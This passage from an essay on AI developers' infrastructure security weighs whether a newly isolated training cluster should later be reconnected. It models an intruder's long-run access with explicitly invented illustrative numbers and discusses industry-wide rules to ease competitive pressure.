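All these difficulties create pressure to reconnect. A team needs a dataset that is on the old storage, or a supplier's monitoring tool works only over the internet, or a researcher wants to check a run from home. Each request is reasonable, and whoever refuses it delays the company's most important project. CISA left the decision to reconnect to an agency's senior leaders, based on their confidence in the work. At an AI company, the leaders making that decision would also be the people who most want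 the training run to start.

The model from the previous section can roughly estimate how much of the benefit would be lost by reconnecting. Suppose an ordinary move leaves an attacker with a 50 percent chance of keeping access, and a deliberate cutover reduces that to 10 percent. Suppose also that lasting separation cuts the attacker's chance of breaking in during a generation from 30 percent to 10 percent. The table uses these invented numbers to show how the long-run share of generations in which the attacker has access would change.

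| | Reconnected afterwards | Kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 46% | 18% |
| Deliberate cutover | 32% | 11% |

On these figures, keeping the new cluster separate helps more than the cutover itself. A developer that carried out all six steps perfectly and then gradually reconnected everything would lose most of the benefit, and would have done better with an ordinary move followed by strict separation. The cutover is still worth doing, especially if an intruder is already in the developer's systems, because separation protects very little if the intruder is inside the new cluster.

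Rules that applied to every company would relieve some of the competitive pressure. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants legislation that could block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. A developer that stopped to finish a cutover would then lose less ground to rivals under the same law. Without such a rule, each company has to decide for itself how many weeks of its lead to give up to remove a possible intruder.
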